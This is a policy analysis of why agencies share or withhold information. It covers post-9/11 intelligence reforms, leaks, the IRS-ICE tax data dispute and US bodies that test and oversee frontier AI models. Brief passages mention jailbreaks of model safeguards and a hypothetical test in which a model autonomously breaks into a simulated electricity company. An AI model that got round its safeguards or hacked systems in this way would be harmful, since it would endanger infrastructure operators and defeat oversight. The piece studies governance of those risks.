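Removing details about the source from a report does not always protect the source. If only three people knew the date of a flight, a report that includes the date still points to the spy. The recipient also loses much of what she needs to judge the report, such as whether the source has lied before.

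The Commission wanted each agency to keep its own database but let users at other agencies search it. Controls would apply to particular data as well as to the network as a whole, and each query would leave a record of who had seen what. Searching would help people who did not know what to ask for, and the record would reassure agencies that doubted others would handle their data carefully. Neither would do much for an agency that feared losing influence, and the Commission proposed reorganisation to address that problem.

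### The reforms and what each was meant to change

#### A director and a framework

In December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. It created a director of national intelligence with "principal authority to ensure maximum availability of and access to intelligence information", within the limits of national security. The director would set common standards for security and computer systems and settle conflicts between sharing information and protecting it. The director was also supposed to check that agencies shared information, which would be hard for the president to do alone.

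The new director had less power over the agencies than the Commission wanted. The Defense Department's allies in Congress held up the bill until it protected the authority of department heads, who still ran most of the intelligence agencies, so an agency that wanted to preserve its autonomy could still appeal to its secretary.

The Act also required the president to set up the Information Sharing Environment. GAO's *Counterterrorism* (2023) describes it as a framework of policies, common standards and technologies for sharing information about terrorism among federal agencies, states, tribes, local governments and private firms. A programme manager would guide the work and assess each agency's progress. The framework mainly made sharing easier and clarified what was allowed, but it gave agencies protecting their influence little new reason to share.

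In January 2009 the director of national intelligence issued a directive to address the most complete kind of withholding, in which an agency never discloses that the information exists. Agencies now had to make their intelligence discoverable to authorised staff elsewhere. The directive also created a way to appeal a refusal, with the director making the final decision. This came close to what the 2005 commission on weapons intelligence had wanted, since the agency holding the information would no longer always decide who could see it.

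#### The National Counterterrorism Center

In 2004 the government had at least four large units analysing terrorism, two at the CIA and one each at the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, and the FBI was building up its own. The 9/11 Commission proposed a single centre, staffed from several agencies, that would combine analysis with planning. If the NSA learned that a suspect was travelling to Bangkok, the centre's staff would work out who he was, assign the CIA to watch him abroad and the FBI to act at home, and track the case.

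This was meant to loosen agencies' hold on their turf. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had asked whether agencies might "give up some of their existing turf and authority" in return for a stronger joint effort, as the armed services had done in the 1980s. The Commission wanted the centre's head to have a say in who ran the counterterrorism units at the CIA, the FBI and elsewhere. Officials there would then have had a reason to please someone outside their own agency.

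Congress created the centre without giving its director that power, and barred the director from directing operations. The centre could pool reports and draw up plans, but it could do little to an agency that ignored a plan.

#### Postings and appraisals

The Commission admired the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which required military officers to work outside their own service to win promotion, and believed it had transformed the Defense Department's culture. The intelligence agencies later adopted a similar rule for promotion to senior posts. An intelligence officer who has worked at the FBI knows whom to call there and has less reason to assume that its agents will mishandle what she sends them.

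In September 2008 the programme manager of the Information Sharing Environment issued guidance that made sharing part of the appraisals of employees whose work involved terrorism information. This was the most direct response to the Commission's complaint, since employees could now be rewarded for sharing information and penalised for hoarding it.

However, the manager who writes an appraisal works for the organization that holds the information and bears the burden of sharing it. If the department with the skills list for staff attorneys had rated employees on sharing, the manager who wanted to send the list might have been rated by someone like the official who stopped him. A supervisor also cannot easily mark an employee down for failing to share something that nobody else knows about. The rating might also have had little effect on pay. In 2009 Congress suspended a Defense Department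 scheme to link intelligence employees' pay more closely to their performance.

### Counting plans instead of answers

GAO keeps a list of government activities that it considers at high risk of failure or waste. It added the sharing of terrorism information in January 2005. According to GAO's *Establishing Effective Mechanisms for Sharing and Managing Terrorism-Related Information*, the government then still had serious trouble analysing key information and getting it promptly to those who needed it. GAO took the subject off the list in February 2017, citing significant progress in how agencies at all levels of government shared intelligence (GAO 2017).

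GAO has five criteria for removing an issue from its High-Risk List: committed leaders, enough capacity, a plan, monitoring and demonstrated progress. These are reasonable tests of whether a government is working on a problem, but they do not measure how many requests agencies refuse or how long they take to answer the rest. In 2013 officials adopted a plan with 16 objectives for the Information Sharing Environment, and by 2017 they had completed 13.

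The remaining three were close to the core of the Commission's proposal: tagging data so that a computer can tell who may see a given record, reliably identifying the person asking, and letting that person find and open information held elsewhere. Without them, an agency must either open a large store of files to everyone on a network or decide on requests one at a time.

Oversight then lapsed. The programme manager's post has been vacant since 2017, and GAO found that nobody had assessed how much work remained on the three objectives, although agencies had continued it. The office of the director of national intelligence sent Congress annual reports for 2017 to 2019 but did not complete those for 2020 and 2021. Officials blamed the vacancy partly on amendments that had made it unclear who could fill the post. GAO finished its audit in November 2022 but could not publish it until June 2023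 because the director's office spent months checking the draft for sensitive information.

Government officials viewed the reforms more favourably, saying that greater sharing had helped to stop several serious attacks and contributed to the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011. This is plausible, especially as the raid drew on years of work by several agencies. But the officials were judging their own reforms, and nobody can say how the same cases would have gone under the old rules.

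### The airliner bomb of December 2009

On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb hidden in his underwear on a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit. It burned without exploding, and passengers overpowered him. Five weeks earlier, his father had warned officials at the US embassy in Nigeria that his son had fallen under the influence of extremists and might be in Yemen.

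The embassy shared the warning in a cable to Washington, and the National Counterterrorism Center entered the son in its main database, which contained about 550,000 people. Separately, the government had intelligence that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was planning attacks and working with a Nigerian. Nobody connected this intelligence with the father's warning. The centre's staff judged that the warning alone did not justify putting the son on the watchlist used to screen passengers, and a misspelling of his name led the State Department to believe that he had no valid US visa.

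President Barack Obama's review concluded in January 2010 that analysts at the CIA and the centre had enough information to uncover the plot but failed to connect it. If so, the case differs from the failures of 2001, when the investigators in New York asked about the Malaysia meeting and got no answer. It also undercuts Sales's suggestion that agencies kept the clues from each other because they wanted influence and turf.

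The Senate Intelligence Committee's review that May was more critical of the agencies. It listed 14 failures, including that the CIA did not distribute some key reporting on Abdulmutallab until after the attack, and that FBI analysts could not open all the relevant reports because of how their computers were set up. Some withholding therefore remained, if the term is taken broadly to include delay, though neither review attributed it to rivalry.

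Both reviews support the Commission's view that the failure to share information was a symptom of a wider problem. The White House found that no process ensured that someone followed each lead to its end, which was meant to be the counterterrorism centre's job. The Commission had imagined the centre tracking a suspect from city to city. In 2009 the centre had the father's warning, but no single team was responsible for finding out what it meant.

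### What pooling can do to judgement

A shared database gives analysts access to more useful information, but the volume of reports makes that information harder to notice. Suppose that agencies pool a million reports a year, of which 100 concern real plots. Even a filter that catches 99 of the 100 and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others would send analysts about 10,100 reports, fewer than 1 percent of which concern real plots. Adding another agency's reports helps only if they contain enough real warnings to justify the extra false alarms.

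Officials' incentives make this worse. The 9/11 Commission noted in 2004 that agencies anxious not to repeat their mistakes were circulating "practically every reported threat, however dubious", even to the president. An official who forwards a weak report is safe from blame if it turns out to be true, while the recipient has to spend time assessing it. In the four years after the Christmas Day attempt, the number of people in the centre's database roughly doubled, to 1.1 million. The attempt may have justified some of this growth, but fear of missing the next attacker probably contributed too.

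Pooling information can also spread a mistake. If three agencies work from separate sources and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is 10.4 percent. If all three rely on one shared report with the same chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong rises to 20 percent, yet their agreement looks just as convincing.

Before the Iraq war of 2003, American agencies took most of their evidence about mobile germ-weapons laboratories from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. His reports circulated widely, but too few people heard that some in the CIA doubted him. More sharing would have helped if it had included those doubts. However, the Commission's plan to remove details of sources from reports could make such errors more likely, because two analysts may not realise that their separate reports come from the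 same source. An anonymous code for each source would reduce the problem with only a small loss of secrecy.

### The case for restriction, and the leaks

Defenders of need-to-know argue that each extra reader adds to the risk of a leak. If one reader in 100,000 leaks in a given year, the chance that a file leaks that year is about 0.1 percent when 100 people can read it and over 99 percent when 500,000 can.

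Restricting access has also failed to stop spies. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, worked on Soviet operations and was authorized to see much of what he sold. Need-to-know rules limit what a traitor can take but do not identify the traitor. The risk also depends on how much each person can access, so an analyst who can open one file when she needs it is much less dangerous than one who can copy the entire collection.

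#### The disclosures of 2010

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 250,000 State Department cables from a military network, along with hundreds of thousands of reports on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. She gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing the material in 2010. The State Department had made its cables available on the network partly to share them more widely after September 11.

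In 2011 Senate testimony quoted by the Congressional Research Service, two Defense Department officials said that much of the trouble came from the large amount of data "accessible with little or no access controls". The 9/11 Commission had asked for shared data with controls on each item and a record of every search, but the government built much of the sharing before the protections. The leak is therefore strong evidence against opening a whole collection to everyone on a network, but weaker evidence against the Commission's proposal.

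The State Department cut off the military network's access to its cable database. The Defense Department stopped most of its classified computers from copying files to discs and other removable devices. In October 2011 Obama ordered every agency with classified networks to set up a programme to detect employees who might misuse them, and created a committee to oversee both the sharing and the protection of classified information.

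Blocking the copying of files still lets honest analysts at other agencies read them, but disconnecting the database kept the cables from every analyst on the network, including those who needed them. Disconnecting it was safer for the State Department, which would have been blamed for a second leak but would not have suffered the consequences if an analyst missed a warning.

#### The disclosures of 2023

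Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. Starting in 2022, he posted classified information on Discord, an online chat service, first typing it out and later photographing printed documents. In 2023 the documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, spread across the internet. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence.

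Teixeira's job gave him access to the systems but no reason to study their contents. The Air Force's inspector general found that his unit had nevertheless invited technicians to intelligence briefings so that they would understand the purpose of their work. Supervisors caught Teixeira looking at material he did not need and told him to stop. In the worst instance of withholding in the case, some colleagues who knew of this deliberately kept details from security officials, fearing that the officials might overreact.

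The controls introduced after 2010 did not prevent this leak. Blocking the use of discs does not stop someone from removing paper documents. Computer logs helped the FBI identify Teixeira after the documents became public, but nobody had used them to stop him during the previous year. Audit trails may reassure an agency that it can identify a leaker, but they offer less reassurance if the leak has already exposed a source. The Defense Department responded by reviewing who received its intelligence, assigning officials to keep track of top secret documents and tightening rules on electronic devices in secure rooms.

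### Privacy: the order against "information silos"

Reformers after September 11 mostly worried about secrets that agencies kept about foreign enemies. Agencies also hold a great deal of information about ordinary people, who supplied it for some other purpose, and barriers between agencies may protect those people.

*Executive Order 14243* (Trump, 2025), issued in March 2025, told agency heads to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records to find waste, fraud and abuse. It gave agencies 30 days to rescind or change guidance that stood in the way. It also called for the federal government to have "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that it helped to fund.

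The order covered far more information than the terrorism reforms had, but opened it to fewer people. The human resources specialist who wanted the skills list would have gained nothing unless someone designated her. The order also left out the item-by-item controls and audit trail that the Commission had proposed. Because it applied only "to the maximum extent consistent with law", it could override an agency's habits and internal rules but not an act of Congress.

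#### The tax records

One such act, from 1976, made tax returns confidential and specified the exceptions in detail. Congress passed it after the Watergate scandal, in which President Richard Nixon's White House tried to use tax records against its enemies. One exception lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) share information for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The requesting agency must supply the taxpayer's name and address and explain why the information is relevant. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive it.

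In February 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked the IRS for extensive information on about 700,000 people under deportation orders. The IRS refused because the request did not meet the legal requirements. In April their parent departments, the Department of Homeland Security and the Treasury Department, signed an agreement on how ICE should request information. Their *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) opens by citing a January 2025 order on foreign terrorists and other security threats, not the March order on silos. Both orders are part of the same push for access, but the March order did not by itself produce the agreement.

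ICE next asked for data on its "full alien population" of more than 7 million, and the IRS again refused. Within a week ICE submitted a third request, for the addresses of 1.28 million people. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), the IRS official in charge of legal approval, who had handled the second refusal, told staff to send nothing until he agreed. Treasury officials told staff to go instead to a different official, who approved the request the same day.

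On 7 August 2025 the IRS gave ICE 47,289 addresses. It had matched fewer than 4 percent of the people on ICE's list, according to press reports collected in TaxProf Blog's *ICE and the IRS* (2025). Accounting Today's *IRS can only give ICE tax data in deportation, criminal cases* reports that the IRS's acting commissioner, Melanie Krause, had resigned as the data-sharing agreement was being completed.

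#### What the courts decided

The rulings so far distinguish between the agreement and the way the IRS carried it out:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | District court, Washington | Blocked further sharing except in strict compliance with the law |
| 5 February 2026 | District court, Massachusetts | Barred ICE and its parent department from using the records |
| 24 February 2026 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to block the agreement, which was probably lawful as written |
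| 8 September 2026 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the November ruling against the IRS's procedure |

The government won in February, when the D.C. Circuit held that the law lets the IRS disclose an address alone in response to a proper request, though critics argued that Congress had never intended this on a mass scale. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains why the same court ruled against the IRS in September. ICE was supposed to supply each taxpayer's address, but the IRS's computers had accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field as a postcode. The IRS admitted that some entries had read "Unknown Address", but estimated that such gaps affected under 5 percent of the people whose addresses it disclosed. The government had also told the district court that a single ICE employee received all the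 records, and one person could hardly be personally engaged in so many investigations.

The government complained that the injunction hindered law enforcement. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote, "But that's a gripe with Congress, not the court" (quoted in Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The First Circuit heard the government's appeal in the Massachusetts case in October. Its judges suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose almost anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

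The IRS twice refused ICE's requests, citing particular defects that it let ICE correct. Judges later found that the disclosure was probably illegal even after the third request. The specific objections and the judges' findings are much better evidence of a genuine legal bar than an agency's general appeal to confidentiality. Without them, the refusals might have looked like a bureaucracy guarding its files.

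The IRS also depends on what people choose to tell it. It has argued in the past that each exception "whittles away at the core promise of the voluntary tax system". The Center for Taxpayer Rights, which advises people on low incomes, told the court that interest in its services had fallen significantly. The drop suggests that some people became more guarded, but it does not show how many stopped filing returns.

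### Which remedies reach which incentives

Reformers have five main ways to change an agency's behaviour, and the evidence for each is uneven:

| Remedy | Incentive it mainly reaches | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Turf, if someone enforces them | Overcame the IRS's refusals, unlawfully; did not end turf fights among intelligence agencies |
| Rewards | Fear of blame, by giving officials something to gain | Little that isolates the effect of appraisals |
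| Joint staffing | Mistrust, and some turf | Encouraging in the armed forces, mixed in counterterrorism |
| Shared databases | Any incentive that works through refusing requests | Warnings reached analysts in 2009, who missed them; large leak in 2010 |
| Legal immunity | Fear of liability | Little direct evidence for officials; a related fix for banks' legal privileges worked |

A command works best when the person giving it can see whether the agency has obeyed. Treasury officials knew exactly which records they wanted and who was holding them up, but a director of national intelligence who tells 16 agencies to share whatever may be useful lacks that information. An inspector general still found turf battles in 2009, so the 2004 command had not been enough, although it was probably too soon to judge the new appraisals.

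Joint staffing did not ensure that agencies shared what they knew about Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009. An FBI-led task force in San Diego had seen his emails to Anwar al-Awlaki, a radical preacher in Yemen, and asked its counterpart in Washington to look into him. A Defense Department investigator on the Washington task force checked Hasan's personnel file and decided that the emails were research. The task forces did not tell Hasan's superiors about the emails, and his colleagues' worries about his extremism did not reach the task forces. Joint staffing had placed the investigator alongside the FBI, but under the FBI's agreement with his department, he still needed its permission to pass on what he learned there.

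Joint staffing seems to have changed the armed forces more, perhaps because Goldwater-Nichols tied promotion to joint service and put joint commanders in charge of operations, while Congress withheld the equivalent power from the National Counterterrorism Center. But the armed forces also had nearly two decades to adapt before the Commission praised the results.

Shared databases bypass reluctant officials, since nobody has to approve each request once the information is there. This makes them the most powerful remedy against an agency that wants to protect its influence. But an agency can defeat them by leaving out its best material or describing it too vaguely for searches to find. Evaluating these databases would therefore require knowing what agencies leave out, which the number of documents in the system does not show.

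Immunity has the weakest record because lawmakers have rarely tried it for officials who share with other agencies. The nearest success is the 2012 amendment on banks' privileged documents, which removed one legal risk and left penalties for misuse in place. Sales's broader proposals would make officials less afraid of personal liability, which makes sense for vague rules about terrorism reports. But at the IRS, personal liability was one of taxpayers' remaining protections. The D.C. Circuit warned in September that government employees face "steep civil and criminal consequences" for wilful disclosure (FedScoop, *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*, 2026).

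The IRS had a check much like the advance rulings that Sales recommends, but Treasury officials bypassed it by choosing a different official to give approval. An advance ruling protects the public only if the people who want the information cannot choose who issues the ruling.

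## Incentives among the United States bodies that oversee AI

The United States has no single AI regulator. Several public bodies evaluate AI systems, regulate them, investigate them or collect reports about them, and each of these AI overseers learns things that the others do not. Most took on this work recently, and nobody has yet published their internal emails the way the Senate published those of Washington Mutual's regulators. The evidence comes mainly from press reports, executive orders and a lawsuit, which reveal much more about who has access to information than about who has refused to share it.

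### Who holds what

| Body | Legal basis | Main sources of information | Duty to share with other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements with developers; no statute defines its tasks | Models that developers submit for testing | None in the June 2026 order |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Licence applications, companies and other agencies | Must exchange information needed to enforce export controls |
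| National Security Agency (NSA) | Intelligence law and the June 2026 order | Its own tests and its own use of models | The 2009 directive on intelligence, if a model test counts as intelligence |
| Energy Department laboratories | Atomic Energy Act | Nuclear expertise and classified tests | Limited by strict rules on weapons data |
| Super Intelligence Force | President's announcement, October 2026 | Its member agencies | None announced |
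| California Office of Emergency Services | State law of 2025 | Developers' incident reports and risk summaries | May send reports to the federal government, but need not |
| New York Department of Financial Services | State law of 2025, in force from January 2027 | Developers' incident reports | Not yet receiving reports |

CAISI tests "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and needs their developers' consent to do so. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In theory CAISI also coordinates federal agencies on AI risks, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that Congress has never written CAISI's responsibilities into law.

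CAISI is also small and unsettled. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent head. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most of the events below took place under the old one.

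The Bureau of Industry and Security decides which technologies may leave the country. It has the clearest claim to other agencies' information, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires them to share information relevant to enforcing export controls, as far as they can without exposing intelligence sources.

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps defend military networks. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) explains that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy inside a government system or using a model to test the security of classified networks. An agency that only uses a model may never learn what testers of that model learn.

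The Energy Department's laboratories know how to build nuclear weapons and can test whether a model would help someone else build one. The Atomic Energy Act restricts weapons data to people who have the right clearance and need the data. The Act could therefore bar a laboratory from telling CAISI what a model got right about bomb design, but the laboratory could usually still say that the model had failed the test.

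President Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it alongside officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff (Xinhua, *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts*, 2026). The News International noted on 5 October that Trump had not said what powers the force would have (*Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). The 2004 intelligence law gives Clayton authority over access to intelligence, but a company's model on a Commerce Department computer may not count as intelligence.

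California's law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. These state offices will have information that federal testers lack, because a company's duty to report continues after a model's release, when voluntary testing is over.

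### The June order and the export controls

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that shifted federal AI testing towards the NSA. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", and must consult CISA and two White House officials on the decision. The Commerce Department had a say in designing the test, but the order does not list it among those the director must consult.

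Under the order, developers may give the government access to a covered model, on terms that include nondisclosure, for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The order rules out mandatory licensing. It does not specify which other agencies may see a model once one has it, or require an agency that discovers a danger to tell the others.

Even the developer may not learn the result of an assessment, since the order has agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained, in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), that developers can decline the program but not the label.

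The section of the order that comes closest to requiring agencies to share information is a separate one on software flaws. It told the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and companies to form a clearinghouse that finds flaws, checks them and distributes fixes.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much blunter power against Anthropic, which had released Fable 5, the public version of the more restricted Mythos 5, on 9 June. The department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all its customers, as Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* recounts. The shutdown lasted 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing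 and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* attributes the directive to concerns about technologies essential to national security and a disagreement over a possible "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Amazon had taken its worries about Anthropic's safety to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. If those worries contributed to the directive, someone passed them to the Commerce Department quickly. That would be an example of agencies sharing information well, although the information would have passed between senior politicians and not necessarily through anyone who had tested the model.

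The directive also hurt the NSA. Defense One reports that parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute. The NSA had been using versions of the model to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI must have had Anthropic's experience in mind, and that the scheme is now voluntary in name only. If so, a developer deciding how much to tell a government tester has to consider what the rest of the government might do with the information.

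### A framework the public cannot read

In August the White House finished the rules for the voluntary scheme and described them to leading AI companies, but did not publish them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the rules cover closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but do not clearly define "state-of-the-art". In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

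Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework and related records (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, officials withheld all 30 records they had found, 60 pages in total. The accompanying index, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), lists the seven-page framework, a draft order and 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model early.

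This refusal does not show that agencies are withholding the framework from each other. The government answered on behalf of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Bureau of Industry and Security and the Treasury. The names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the National Cyber Director, yet one of the 28 messages was a letter from the Commerce Department. The department may well have got the names from the director's office, though a company could also have supplied them.

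One of the government's legal grounds, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, is meant to promote sharing between agencies. It keeps certain information about cyber threats out of public records so that companies will supply it and federal agencies can share it among themselves. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) also quotes a report that, under the planned framework, the White House would check models' hacking abilities and then share the models with federal agencies and trusted companies.

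Secrecy towards the public can still leave some officials uninformed. An agency or state outside the scheme may not know what to ask for, just as the CIA could not ask about Venona. Josh Becker, a California state senator whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, supported a nonprofit's lawsuit to obtain federal AI rules in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). He presumably had no better way to get the rules himself.

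CAISI's pause in publishing reports may have a similar effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the June order. Every agency and state office can read a published report without anyone having to approve a request. Without one, each has to know that a test took place, find the right person at CAISI and ask.

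### The incentives between particular bodies

#### CAISI and the NSA: turf

The Washington Post reported in May that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test AI models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The June order then gave the NSA the most important decision. Sales would expect rivalry to be worst here, because the NSA and the Commerce Department test the same models for the same hacking abilities and want the same officials to rely on their results.

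The loss of influence may affect CAISI more than the NSA. CAISI used to show Congress and the White House what it could do by publishing reports. Without those reports, its unpublished findings are most of what it has to offer, and if it gave one to the NSA, the larger agency could present it as its own. This is only an inference from the incentives. No source reports that either body has refused to give the other a test result, and in April both had access to Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's model.

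Having CAISI report to the White House, as requested, could help or hurt information sharing. In Tai's model, agencies share more readily when the principal can see which agency supplied a lead, and a White House office that received findings directly from CAISI would know their source. But that office could also decide which agencies receive the findings.

#### The NSA and the export-control office: autonomy

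The NSA's documented loss of Mythos 5 gives the agency a reason to be careful about what it shares. If NSA analysts found a new way around the model's safeguards and told the Bureau of Industry and Security, the bureau might issue another directive and take away a tool the analysts use every day. The bureau would be doing its job, just as the FBI could spoil a CIA operation by arresting a double agent.

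The Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, has designated Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and the NSA relies on exceptions to keep using the company's models. An agency in that position might prefer not to draw attention to the models' faults, though nobody has reported that the NSA withheld anything for this reason. It could instead tell the bureau more, for example by explaining in advance which of its operations a shutdown would interrupt.

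#### CAISI and CISA: promises to developers

In April the NSA and CAISI had Mythos Preview but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). This was a serious gap because CISA would have to warn hospitals and water companies about a model that could break into their systems. One agency was not necessarily withholding from another, because Anthropic controlled the model and the White House was still negotiating over access.

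CAISI could have shared its test results with CISA without sharing the model, but it is not publicly known whether it did. If it did not, its promises to Anthropic are a more likely reason than rivalry, because CISA does not run competing model evaluations. CAISI depends on the voluntary cooperation of companies that regard the capabilities of an unreleased model as a commercial secret.

#### Officials and blame

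An official who passes on a developer's secrets without authority risks prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act. CAISI's staff also have little job security. A director hired in April lost the post within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The former officials who described the centre's new reporting line asked for anonymity so that current staff would not suffer for it. This is evidence of a fear of talking to reporters, and the same people would probably also be cautious about an unusual request from another agency.

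They could also fear being blamed for staying silent. If a model shut down a city's hospitals and it emerged that CAISI had known of the danger for a month, critics would be unlikely to accept a confidentiality agreement as an excuse.

#### California and the federal government: mistrust

California's emergency office may send developers' reports to the federal government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. It has a particular reason to mistrust the federal government, because in December 2025 Trump signed an order that opposes much state regulation of AI (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025) explains that the order directs the attorney general to sue states over AI laws the attorney general considers unlawful, and ties some federal funding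 to a state's AI laws.

A California official might therefore worry that shared incident reports would be used as evidence that the state's law burdens companies. Better computer security would not ease that worry, because it concerns how the recipient would use the reports. The federal threat is documented, but its effect on California's emergency office is inferred.

### A dangerous capability found before release

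Suppose CAISI is testing an unreleased model three weeks before its launch. In a simulation of an electricity company, the model finds an unknown flaw in widely used control software and breaks in without human help. CAISI's agreement with the developer allows it to share results only with federal agencies that accept the same confidentiality terms.

The evaluator has learned that the control software has a flaw, which matters to every company that uses the software. It has also learned that this model can find and exploit such flaws, which is the developer's secret.

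#### Whom it may tell

CAISI may share its findings with the developer, since developers cooperate in large part to get help fixing their models. It may also share them with the NSA and CISA if those agencies accept the agreement's terms. The export-control office must accept the same terms, even though it is in the same department as CAISI. CAISI needs the developer's consent to share findings with California's emergency office or a foreign AI institute.

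The flaw in the software is easier to share because CAISI could report it to the Treasury's clearinghouse without naming the model, much as the 9/11 Commission wanted analysts to separate a fact from its source. The software's maker could then fix the flaw before the launch. However, only a handful of companies have models this capable, so an experienced reader might guess which company had found the flaw.

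It would be harder for CISA to ask for the finding than for CAISI to send it. To justify access, CISA might have to explain why this model threatens electricity companies, which it could not do without the test result. The FDIC had the same problem when it needed Washington Mutual's files to show why it should have access to them.

#### Whom it must tell

The June order does not require CAISI to tell anyone what its test found. If the NSA's own test missed the capability, the director could decide that the model was not a covered frontier model without hearing of CAISI's result.

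Export law is the most likely source of a duty to share the finding. If the Commerce Department had already restricted the model, the finding would probably be relevant to enforcing that restriction, and CAISI would have to pass it to the enforcers. If nobody had restricted the model, the duty would be much less clear, because a lawyer could argue that the law covers information relevant to enforcing existing controls, not information that might persuade the bureau to impose new ones.

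State law would not fill the gap. California law places duties on the developer, and a dangerous capability that appears only in a test would probably not count as a critical safety incident. The developer might mention the capability in a later summary of its risk assessments, possibly after the launch.

#### What it would lose

The risk of sharing information with another agency depends more on what that agency can do than on how careful it is. Suppose CAISI receives 10 points' worth of useful information a year from each of five developers. If one of them suffers because of something CAISI passed on, all five become guarded and supply only 4 points' worth each for a year, so CAISI loses 30 points. It gains 1 point of goodwill by telling another agency.

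If CAISI tells CISA, there is a 2 percent chance of a damaging leak, so CAISI gains 0.4 points on average (1 − 0.02 × 30). If it tells the export-control office, there is a 20 percent chance that the office will shut the model down, as it did with Anthropic's, so CAISI loses 5 points on average (1 − 0.2 × 30). CAISI therefore tells CISA but not the export-control office, even if warning the office is worth 50 points to the government as a whole.

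CAISI would hesitate to tell the export-control office in this example because that office is the agency best able to stop a dangerous model from spreading abroad. The office has not leaked or misused the information, so restricting copies or logging readers would achieve little. Requiring the office to consult CAISI before acting on its findings might help more, since the two could look for a remedy short of a shutdown, such as delaying the launch until the developer has fixed its safeguards.

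The conclusion changes if testing is mandatory. Developers would keep submitting their models after a shutdown, even if they became less frank, so CAISI would have less to lose by sharing information with anyone.

### Three bills

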